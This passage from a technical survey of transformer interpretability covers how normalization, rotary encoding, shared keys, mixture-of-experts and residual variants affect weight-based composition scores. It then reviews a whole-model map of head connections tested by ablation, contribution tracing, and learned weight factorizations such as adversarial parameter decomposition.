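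When a model normalizes its queries, an earlier component can lower attention by writing along a direction that the QK matrix ignores. Suppose a head's keys are always $(1,0)$ and its query is $(1,0)$, which gives a score of 1. An earlier component then adds $(0,1)$ to the query. The keys' second coordinate is always zero, so the Q-composition product is zero, but normalization turns the new query $(1,1)$ into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the score falls to 0.71. For such models, it makes sense to score the query weights on their own as well as the whole QK matrix.

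Where a model normalizes can also change what its heads learn. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) reports that heads often put nearly all their attention on one token in models that normalized the stream before each layer, but not in models that normalized queries, keys and values instead.

### Rotary encoding: one QK matrix for each distance

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream. Most later models use rotary position encoding, which puts nothing in the stream and instead rotates queries and keys. It groups a head's coordinates into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let $R_i$ be the rotation at position $i$. The dot product of the rotated query and key is

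$$(R_i W_Q^\top x_i)^\top (R_j W_K^\top x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q R_i^\top R_j W_K^\top\, x_j.$$

Turning back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ steps amounts to turning back by $n = i - j$ steps, so $R_i^\top R_j = R_n^\top$. The head therefore has a different QK matrix for each distance $n$ between the tokens:

$$W_{QK}^{(n)} = W_Q R_n^\top W_K^\top.$$

For example, in a head with a single pair of coordinates that turns by 60° per token, a token's query might be $(1,0)$. The table shows this query's scores with two different keys.

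| Distance $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Key $(0.5, 0.87)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The first key matches the query perfectly at distance 0 and opposes it at distance 3. The second key matches best at distance 1. If every token had this query and the second key, for instance because all stream vectors share a component, the head would favor the previous token regardless of the words.

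The plain product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the matrix for distance 0, so it describes how a token attends to itself. Induction heads and previous-token heads work by attending to earlier tokens instead. The plain product approximates the matrices for other distances well in heads that match content through slowly rotating coordinate pairs, but poorly in heads that use fast pairs to find a particular distance. In the original design, the fastest pair rotates by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that.

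The rotation does not change the rank of the QK matrix or the subspaces from which the head forms its queries and keys, so the Projection Kernel is the same at every distance. The singular vectors within those subspaces can change, and so can the composition scores. In the two-dimensional example, if both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the identity, the QK matrix is $I$ at distance 0 and $-I$ at distance 3. These two matrices have the same singular values and the same composition score with any writer, but a match raises the attention score at distance 0 and lowers it at distance 3.

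For a particular prompt, we know the positions, so we can use the rotation matrix for the actual distance. Without a prompt, we have to choose a range of distances and compute the product for each. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) includes the rotation in a measure of how strongly parts of the query and key weights interact. Scores that use the position vectors also need a substitute, which Wang estimates from activations.

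Some architectures avoid part of the problem. BLOOM-560M, which Yamagiwa and colleagues tested, lowers each attention score by a penalty that grows with distance, so the QK matrix itself stays fixed. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 coordinates of each query and key, so its QK matrix is a fixed part plus a rotating part, which can be analyzed separately. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 has no position encoding in any layer. An ordinary attention layer without position encoding uses the same QK matrix at every distance.

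### Heads that share keys and values

A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. Grouped-query attention saves memory by sharing these keys and values across several heads. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, each layer has 14 heads with their own query and output weights but only two sets of key and value weights, so seven heads share each set.

Yamagiwa and colleagues analyzed Qwen2 by copying the shared weights to every head that uses them. All seven heads in a group then have identical Projection Kernel key and value scores with any earlier writer. The composition score can still differ between these heads, because it also depends on each head's own query or output weights. The ties made it hard to tell which heads collect information from many others, so they left Qwen2 out of that analysis.

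The ties also affect the test of whether heads with the same role have similar weights. The test ranks pairs of heads by the similarity of their weights, such as their key weights, and measures how early pairs from the same class appear in the ranking. On key weights in BLOOM, where every head has its own, the kernel has an average PR-AUC of 0.042, while linear CKA, a general measure of matrix similarity, scores 0.000. In Qwen2, the kernel scores 0.048 and linear CKA scores 0.046.

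Nearly all of the Qwen2 result comes from heads sharing key weights. Qwen2's 336 heads form 1,008 pairs with identical key weights, and these pairs rank at the top. Some pairs belong to the same class, by chance or otherwise; the nine induction heads, for example, use only three sets of key weights. These ties alone give an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.046, if the curve starts at a precision of one, as usual, and runs in a straight line to the point after them. The result on key weights is therefore good evidence for the kernel in BLOOM but almost none in Qwen2. A fairer analysis would count each set of key and value weights as one reader, with seven heads that use what it reads.

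Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in earlier models, shares weights in another way. Each layer compresses the stream into a shorter vector, from which all its heads form their keys and values. The key weights of head $h$ are $W_K = D U_h$, where $D$ is the shared compression matrix and $U_h$ is specific to the head. We can still multiply the factors to compute a QK matrix, though in practice a separate part of the key carries the rotary encoding. Because all heads in the layer read from the same subspace, determined by $D$, they overlap more than independent heads would. With 64 dimensions per head and a shared vector of width 256, two unrelated heads would have an expected kernel of $64^2/256 = 16$, compared with 5.3 in GPT-2 small. We should use this higher baseline when comparing heads within a layer.

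DeepSeek-V4 uses one vector as both key and value, and all heads in a layer share it. The heads differ only in their query and output weights. K-composition and V-composition therefore read through the same matrix, and a score based on that matrix alone can't distinguish them. Because the values are also keys, they are rotated too. The model then rotates the output back by the query's position, which leaves a rotation by the distance between the tokens, so part of the OV matrix also depends on that distance.

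To save more memory, DeepSeek-V4 also merges the vectors of several neighboring tokens into one, with separate learned weights for each coordinate that depend on the text. If $S_j$ is the diagonal matrix of these weights for token $j$, then, leaving aside the rotation and normalization, its contribution to a head's output is proportional to

$$W_O\, S_j\, W_{KV}^\top\, x_j.$$

There is no fixed OV matrix here, because $S_j$ sits between the two factors. The weights still determine which subspaces the layer reads from and writes to, but they no longer determine which read direction leads to which write direction.

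### Layers that choose their neurons

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. The product of one neuron's write direction and another's read direction is still easy to compute, but the connection is available only at tokens where the model selects both neurons' experts. If each layer used 3% of its experts and chose them independently of other layers, a given connection would be available at about one token in a thousand.

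Selecting experts also involves reading from the stream. A routing matrix usually has one row for each expert, and the layer selects experts by multiplying these rows by the stream. Multiplying a row by an earlier component's write matrix shows what that component could write to make the expert more likely to run. A component can therefore affect the next layer by changing which neurons are present, even if it writes nothing those neurons read. DeepSeek-V4's first few layers instead assign experts by a fixed function of the token's identity, so the available neurons are known before the model runs.

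### Streams that are no longer plain sums

In all these designs, components still add their outputs to the stream with equal weight. Attention residuals change this. The input to layer $\ell$ becomes a weighted average of the token embedding and the outputs $v_i$ of all earlier layers:

$$x_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} \alpha_{i\to\ell}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell} \propto \exp\!\big(w_\ell^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big),$$

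where $w_\ell$ is a learned vector and the weights $\alpha$ sum to one. The Kimi Team introduced the method because a plain sum gives a layer no way to select particular earlier outputs. A cheaper version adds up the outputs within a block of layers as usual and applies the weights only to whole blocks. In the team's scaling experiments, this version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses it with blocks of four attention layers and four mixture-of-experts layers.

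A component with read matrix $R$ now receives $\sum_i \alpha_{i\to\ell}\,Rv_i$. The product $RW$ still shows what information can pass and along which directions, and its sign still holds because the weights are positive, but the strength of the connection varies by reader and by token. Since the weights sum to one, a layer whose output gets more weight can reduce what a reader receives from the other layers. The vector $w_\ell$ is fixed, so its product with a write matrix shows which outputs would get more weight.

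These conclusions depend on how the average is computed. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) addresses whether it should run over cumulative states or over each layer's own change. With cumulative states, an early output is part of every later state, so its total weight is the sum of those states' weights. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) computes separate sets of weights for different parts of the vector, so even an output's direction can change before it reaches a reader.

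Hyper-connections keep several streams of width $d$ side by side. DeepSeek-V4 uses a version of them. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, adds its output to each stream with another set of weights, and mixes the streams. Let the row vector $a_\ell$ hold layer $\ell$'s reading weights, the column vector $c_k$ layer $k$'s writing weights, and the matrix $B_m$ the mixing at layer $m$. Following the update rule from layer $k$ to a later layer $\ell$ shows that the output of $k$ arrives multiplied by

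$$\kappa_{k\to\ell} = a_\ell\,B_{\ell-1}\cdots B_{k+1}\,c_k.$$

This is a single number because the mixing combines whole streams, not coordinates within a stream. So $RW$ again gives the directions, and $\kappa$ gives the strength. In DeepSeek-V4, all these weights depend partly on the token, but they are nonnegative, so $\kappa$ can't reverse a connection.

Suppose a model has two streams, a layer writes only to the first, and one intervening layer mixes a tenth of each stream into the other. A reader with weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ receives $0.9\cdot0.9 + 0.1\cdot0.1 = 0.82$ of the output, and one with weights $(0.1, 0.9)$ receives 0.18. Trained models may mix even less. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that the mixing matrices of DeepSeek-V4's type of hyper-connections, and of two variants, stay close to the identity after training. If the matrices are close to the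 identity, $\kappa \approx a_\ell c_k$, so $\kappa$ depends mainly on whether the writer and the reader use the same streams, and hardly on the layers between them.

### Do routing weights show what a layer uses?

Attention residuals produce a weight for every earlier source at every read. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether these weights directly show what each layer takes in, using two models with 0.6 billion parameters. One was trained from scratch with the block version of attention residuals. The other was an ordinary Qwen3 model loaded into the same software, with these weights fixed so that 84% went to the current block whatever the text.

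The task was to look up a value in a short list of key-value pairs and choose it from four options. Javadov removed one type of source at a time, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. In the ordinary model, the results reflected only the fixed weights. Removing the current block lowered the log-probability by 8.2, and removing any other source changed it by 0.02 or less. These are the results for the model trained with attention residuals:

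| Source | Weight in attention layers | Drop when removed | Weight in MLP layers | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Last completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

Removing the source with the largest weight never did the most damage. In MLP layers, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current block but five times the effect. Almost all of that effect came from the first third of the model. Older blocks mattered only to attention in the last third.

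The comparison exaggerates the mismatch somewhat. The weights are averages over all depths at the final token, but the removals were not limited to that token. The embedding is also one of only two sources in the earliest layers, so removing it there changes much more than its average weight suggests. The study covers one trained model and one artificial task, on which the model got 54% of answers right.

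A routing weight is also only one factor in the term a layer receives, $\alpha_{i\to\ell}\,Rv_i$. A source with a large weight therefore contributes little if its output is small or lies along directions that $R$ does not read. Javadov measured the weights but not the full terms, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch would disappear if one used them instead.

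## Mapping every possible connection in a model

Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* starts from the whole model, whereas most of the methods so far start from a known behaviour or a chosen component. Wang scored every pair of components that could communicate, and only then looked for known circuits among the results. The study covers seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

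### Scoring billions of pairs

The map includes all heads and neurons, the embedding and unembedding matrices and, in GPT-2, the learned position vectors. A pair of components is a candidate connection if the one that writes to the residual stream acts before the one that reads from it. A head can feed the neurons of its own layer in GPT-2 but not in Pythia, where a layer's heads and neurons all read the same input.

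| Candidate connections | GPT-2 small | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Head to head (three per pair) | 28,512 | 1,523,712 |
| Between heads and neurons | 10.2 million | 1.04 billion |
| Neuron to neuron | 623 million | 133 billion |
| Involving embeddings, positions or unembedding | 111,600 | 1,052,672 |

Multiplying full matrices for every pair in Pythia-6.9B would take about $10^{17}$ operations. Wang gets exactly the same scores from much smaller products. For K-composition, let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the reader and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the writer. Then

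$$\|W_{QK}W_{OV}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top g_Q\, X\, g_V\big), \qquad X = W_K^\top W_O,\quad g_Q = W_Q^\top W_Q,\quad g_V = W_V^\top W_V,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In GPT-2 small, all the matrices on the right are 64 by 64. The matrices $g_Q$ and $g_V$ belong to single heads, so they need computing only once, and only $X$ is specific to the pair.

Scoring all head pairs on one consumer graphics card takes 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B. Scoring the rest of the map, mostly neuron pairs, brings the totals to 15 seconds and 11 minutes. All scores use weights with the fixed part of normalization folded in.

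### Two baselines

The first baseline assumes that the writer's directions are randomly rotated, in which case the squared score $C^2$ would average $1/d$, with the variance given earlier. Wang expresses each pair's difference from this average in standard deviations, $z$, and calls a pair super-coupled if $z \geq 2$ and avoidant if $z \leq -2$.

This test is too weak for choosing edges. In GPT-2 small, 47% of head connections are super-coupled, so the graph would have about 13,400 edges. Training makes components favour some parts of the residual stream over others, so almost no two of them look randomly oriented relative to each other.

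A connection can also have a large $z$ but a small score. Wang's example is the connection from head 4.7 to head 8.10 in GPT-2 small, which has $z = 15.7$. For this pair, no overlap would give $z = -36$, so one standard deviation is 1/36 of the chance level. The squared score is therefore 44% above chance, and the score is about 0.043, compared with 0.036 at chance.

The second baseline compares each pair with others of its kind. Wang groups the candidates by type of connection and by the number of layers between writer and reader, so that K-composition pairs three layers apart form one group. Within each group,

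$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \mathrm{med}}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}},$$

where med is the group's median score and MAD is the median distance from that median. The constant makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution. Medians matter here because the strongest pairs inflate an ordinary standard deviation by up to a factor of five. Using means and standard deviations instead would remove 61% of the edges.

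The last step controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected edges that are only chance extremes. Each $z_e$ gives a p-value, the probability that a typical pair of that kind would score at least as high. For each type of connection, Wang sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

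If this keeps 350 of the 9,504 candidates for one type, the cutoff is $p = 0.0018$, or about 2.9 standard deviations. About 17 typical pairs would pass by chance, which is 5% of 350.

In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 head connections remain. The 5% limit applies to pairs that are no stronger than their peers. It does not limit how many selected pairs exchange nothing useful, and a rejected pair may still communicate.

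### Coupled and avoidant heads

Averaged over the three types of composition, 70 to 89% of each model's head pairs lie at least two standard deviations from chance. The table gives the shares above and below chance.

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
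| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

The most consistent pattern is that at least half of all value connections are avoidant. The two components in an avoidant connection share less of the stream than two random components would, but they usually still share some. The median avoidant value connection in GPT-2 small has $z = -10$. If its standard deviation were the same as in the example above, its squared score would be 28% below chance. Two neurons can't form an avoidant pair, because even perpendicular directions lie only 0.7 standard deviations below the average for random ones.

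Wang leaves open why avoidance is so common in value connections. In GPT-2 small, avoidant pairs of all three types are concentrated among the heads of layers 7 to 11. Only some of these heads couple to the unembedding above chance, and others fall below it, so they don't all appear to write for the output instead of for each other.

Wang finds other patterns by averaging the map by layer. The heads of layer 0 couple less than expected by chance to those of layers 1 to 7, but strongly to layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding. The position vectors couple to heads in layers 1 and 2, but less than expected by chance to almost all other heads. Neurons in later layers couple more often to the token embedding: the share of neurons above chance minus the share below is 8% in layer 0 and 88% in layer 11.

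Before training, only 2 to 3% of pairs lie beyond two standard deviations on either side, as expected for random weights. Pythia's saved checkpoints show what happens next. These are the shares above and below chance in Pythia-160m:

| Training step | K-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 22% / 45% |
| 16,000 | 58% / 22% | 25% / 56% |
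| 143,000 | 50% / 27% | 21% / 63% |

Coupling appears within the first thousand steps, and most avoidance develops later. Pythia-2.8B follows the same order, with the share of value connections that are avoidant rising from 0% at step 1,000 to 9% at step 4,000 and 50% at the end. The two stages overlap slightly more than Wang describes, since 7% of value connections in the smaller model are already avoidant at step 1,000. After that step, the share of super-coupled key connections falls, but their median $z$ rises from 4 to 7, so the model ends with fewer but more distinct such connections.

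### The graph of heads

To look for larger structures in GPT-2 small, Wang linked two heads if the second baseline selected at least one of their three connections. This joined 133 of the 144 heads into one network. The Louvain algorithm then divided the network into five communities, which are groups with more links inside them than random linking would produce. The communities contain 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, and each spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

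The algorithm's output depends on a random starting order, so Wang ran it ten times and got similar but not identical partitions. In every run, the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) were in the same community as name movers 9.6 and 9.9. The third name mover, 10.0, was never in that community.

Previous-token head 4.11, which has the highest K-composition score with each of the five, is in the same community. In a replication included with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis found that the same kind of connection was dominant in two-layer models. The match is weaker evidence if 4.11 also ranks first for other kinds of heads. Wang does not report how often it does, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that 4.11's output directions overlap strongly with the key directions of many later heads.

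Wang also concludes that communication is long-range. About 6% of head pairs one to five layers apart are linked, compared with 11 to 14% of those seven or more layers apart. However, the selection compares pairs only with others the same distance apart, so the higher share means that distant pairs include more outliers for their distance. They may not have higher scores than nearby pairs. When measured against the random-rotation baseline, coupling is most common between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later.

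### Freezing a community

Wang tested whether the 30-head community that contains the induction heads is also responsible for copying from context. Each prompt has 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again, so the model can predict only the second block, by copying the first. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, where loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. GPT-2 small has an induction gain of 12.4 nats.

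Wang removed a head by replacing its attention-weighted value vector with its average, so the head wrote the same vector at every position. The controls were five random sets of heads with the same number in each layer. The last column shows the damage on ordinary text.

| Frozen heads | Induction gain lost | Lost with random heads (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
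| Head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| All except the induction heads | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

The community contains most of what GPT-2 small needs for this task, including heads that a search for induction behaviour would miss. It also contains much redundancy. Head 4.11 and the other 24 heads matter little separately, but freezing them together removes 72.9% of the gain. Although head 4.11 is the strongest key writer to every induction head, the model hardly needs it as long as the others work. One candidate to replace it is head 2.2, which Wang and colleagues also class as a previous-token head.

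Such redundancy occurs even in very small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, removing either the strongest induction head or all the others left accuracy at about 98%.

Wang repeated the test on five other models. The random sets for GPT-2 small differ from those above.

| Model | Heads in community | Lost, five induction heads | Lost, whole community | Lost, random heads in same layers | Lost, random heads outside community |
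|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the best support. Its five induction heads hardly matter on their own, but its community, an eighth of all heads, accounts for nearly all the gain. The GPT-Neo result is not useful evidence because random heads do almost as much damage, and Wang treats it that way. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of the model's heads, so many that half of the heads in the layer-matched control belong to it. Freezing 443 heads from outside the community removes only 2.9% of the gain, so the boundary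 does separate heads that matter for induction from heads that don't, but a community this large doesn't locate the ability very precisely.

Random heads are also a fairly weak control. Wang froze only the community whose function was known in advance, so nobody knows whether freezing another whole community in GPT-2 small would do similar damage, or what the other four do.

An ablation like this is necessary because a clear statistical pattern may have no function. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tended to concentrate their attention on the same inputs. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the chosen groups hurt predictions more than removing random heads. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the grouping was three standard deviations better than one based on random divisions of the data, yet removing the group improved predictions.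 Xu therefore treats a group as a proposal until an ablation confirms it. The OLMo 1B test is weak because the model got only 1% of the synthetic examples right before any heads were removed. Wang's map has not been tested on a mixture-of-experts model.

### Two directions for the whole model

Wang also combined the scores of all heads to find directions in the stream that the whole model uses. Treat a unit vector $v$ as a writer, and let $X$ be any one of a head's matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, or an embedding, position or unembedding matrix, with its columns in the stream. The squared scores add up to

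$$\sum_X \frac{\|X^\top v\|^2}{\|X\|_F^2} = v^\top S\,v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions with the highest totals. Wang takes the top ten and keeps the two whose squared score with the position matrix is highest relative to their squared score with the token embedding. Wang chooses these because induction depends on position, and deleting directions that carry token content would damage the model's behavior in general.

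GPT-2's weights contain a position matrix, but those of rotary models don't, so for rotary models the method needs activations as well as weights. For Pythia, Wang ran 32 sequences of random tokens and averaged the residual stream at each position in the middle layer. Averaging cancels most of the token content, and subtracting the mean over positions leaves what varies with position. Using 4 or 128 sequences gave the same two directions in Pythia-160m.

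The sum loses some information that the composition score keeps. A direction that many heads read but none write can have a high total even though it connects nothing. The sum also uses $W_K$ on its own, so it counts key directions that no query matches.

Wang deleted the two directions by replacing the stream vector $x$ with $x - VV^\top x$ before every layer and before the unembedding, where the columns of $V$ are the two directions. The table compares this with deleting the two directions along which the middle layer's activations vary most on ordinary text, found by activation PCA. Each cell gives the share of the induction gain removed and the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

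| Model | Pooled weights | Activation PCA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain in these models. Wang left out GPT-Neo, where random deletions removed 60 to 98% of the gain.

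Deleting the activation PCA directions removes more of the gain than deleting the pooled-weight directions in GPT-2 medium and large, and nearly as much in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In the GPT-2 models, however, deleting the pooled-weight directions does less damage to ordinary prediction. In GPT-2 small, deleting the two pooled-weight directions raises the loss on the first, unpredictable block by 0.3 nats, compared with 5.8 for activation PCA. Even so, the deletion isn't specific to induction. Freezing the 30-head community removed slightly more of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, a third as much as the deletion did.

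In the rotary models, the loss on ordinary text rises by more than 8 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of 10.8 nats, so these models can hardly predict text after the deletion. They can't copy either, but that is weak evidence about what the two directions do for induction in particular. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of the position matrix works at least as well, removing 87.9% of the gain while raising the loss by 6.5 nats.

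The rule for choosing directions has some effect. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions with the largest eigenvalues, regardless of position, removes only 46% of the gain. In GPT-2 small, deleting the main directions of the position matrix alone removes 31.3%. The evidence that a small subspace is especially important to induction is therefore reasonable in GPT-2 small and large but poor in Pythia.

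### Reconciling the map with reports of noise

Merullo and colleagues found whole-matrix scores too noisy in GPT-2 small, the same model in which Wang's map recovers the induction circuit. The scores failed on narrow query and value connections, whereas the key connection from head 4.11 to the induction heads appears to be spread over many components, which suits a whole-matrix score better. Wang does not report how the map ranks the query and value pairs on which the scores failed, so its success with induction doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

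Merullo and colleagues compared raw scores between heads, whereas Wang compares each pair's score with those of other pairs of the same type and distance, which removes some of the differences between layers. Wang also folds the weights first. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not do this in their detection test, and Wang did not repeat that test.

Merullo and colleagues thought that query and key scores could not be calculated cleanly for rotary models. Wang reports these scores for Pythia but describes no correction for the rotation of queries and keys, so the scores are exact only when a token attends to itself. The rotation does not affect value scores, so the finding that value connections are mostly avoidant also holds for Pythia.

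### From possible connections to actual contributions

The map shows only possible connections. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) measure how much each component contributes on a given text. For a writer and a later head, they calculate how much the writer's output adds to the head's attention score for each token. They then take the standard deviation across tokens, because only differences between tokens' scores affect attention. For a later MLP, they use the length of the writer's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

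They checked the scores by removing one component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores ranked the components of a layer in much the same order as the resulting damage did, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96. Each removal cut all of a component's connections to later attention layers, or all of those to later MLPs, so the test supports a component's total scores more than the score of any single connection.

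Chen and colleagues also traced contributions backward through GPT-2 small on 100 IOI prompts. Previous-token heads appeared among the sources of the induction heads' keys in 98% of the traces, which agrees with Wang's map. S-inhibition heads appeared among the sources of the name movers' queries in every trace, usually ranked first. This is one of the connections Merullo and colleagues could not find with whole-matrix scores.

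Contributions can also be misleading. Components in layer 0 received high scores on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task. Chen and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a third one, so that there was nothing to inhibit. The known circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 then appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of the layer-0 components hardly changed. The researchers compare these layer-0 components to a bias term, which adds much the same thing whatever the input.

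## Learning a factorization of the weights

Every score so far compares components that come either from the architecture, as heads and neurons do, or from an SVD. Another way to get components is to train a large set of rank-one matrices by gradient descent until they add up to the model's weights and only a few of them matter at any given token.

A trained factorization can have more parts than the matrix's rank, which a head like 0.7 in GPT-2 small may need. The parts don't have to be perpendicular. Training can also select them by their effect on the model's predictions, whereas the SVD ranks parts only by their size within their own matrix.

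Suppose three features lie in a plane along unit vectors $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, at 120° to each other, and only one occurs at a time. A matrix that copies each of them is

$$f_1f_1^\top + f_2f_2^\top + f_3f_3^\top = 1.5\,I.$$

The matrix has rank two and both singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular directions give a valid SVD. The three features can't be identified from the matrix alone, so a method needs input data to find them. The features also overlap because they are packed tightly. On the input $f_1$, the other two parts together contribute $0.5f_1$, so dropping them shrinks the output by a third. In hundreds of dimensions, features can overlap much less.

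Braun and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each component was a full set of model weights, so a hundred components took a hundred times the model's memory. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, in which each component is a rank-one part of a single matrix. The method trains a second network to predict which components matter for a given input, and checks the predictions by switching off other components at random.

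Random checks were too weak for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the reconstruction worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations during training.

### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

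Each subcomponent reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the equation holds exactly throughout training.

A separate network gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output, and an importance of 1 means that it must be kept. The remainder always has importance 0. The network receives the inputs to all the decomposed matrices over the whole text, including later tokens. In the main experiment, its dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study.

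Training tests the importance values with masks, which are numbers that scale the subcomponents:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top + r_\Delta\,\Delta,$$

where every $r$ lies between 0 and 1. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is 1 whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can take any value. The masked model should make the same predictions as the original for every choice of $r$. Nobody can check all choices, so VPD draws some values of $r$ at random and sets others by gradient ascent, which looks for the masks that do the most damage.

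The training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original predictions with random masks | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same with damaging masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of $g_c^p$, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Sum of $g_c^p\log_2(1+n_c)$, averaged over tokens, where $n_c$ is the total of $g_c^p$ over the batch | 0.0001 |
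| Remainder | Mean squared entry of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At $p = 2$, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the importance term, which makes the early stages easier to optimize. At $p = 0.4$, the same importance adds about 0.4. This penalizes small importances more heavily, so training pushes them to zero.

### Two parts that cancel

VPD doesn't simply remove all the unimportant parts together, because the effects of removing several parts can cancel. For example, the one-row matrix $W = (3, -3)$ can be split into part A, which multiplies the first coordinate by 3, and part B, which multiplies the second by $-3$. On the input $(1,1)$, A contributes 3 and B contributes $-3$, so the output is 0. Removing both parts leaves the output at 0, but removing only A changes it to $-3$.

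The table gives the squared error of this output for different importance values. (VPD itself compares the model's final predictions.)

| Importance of A, B | Masks equal to importance | Random masks, on average | Most damaging masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 1, 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 2.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

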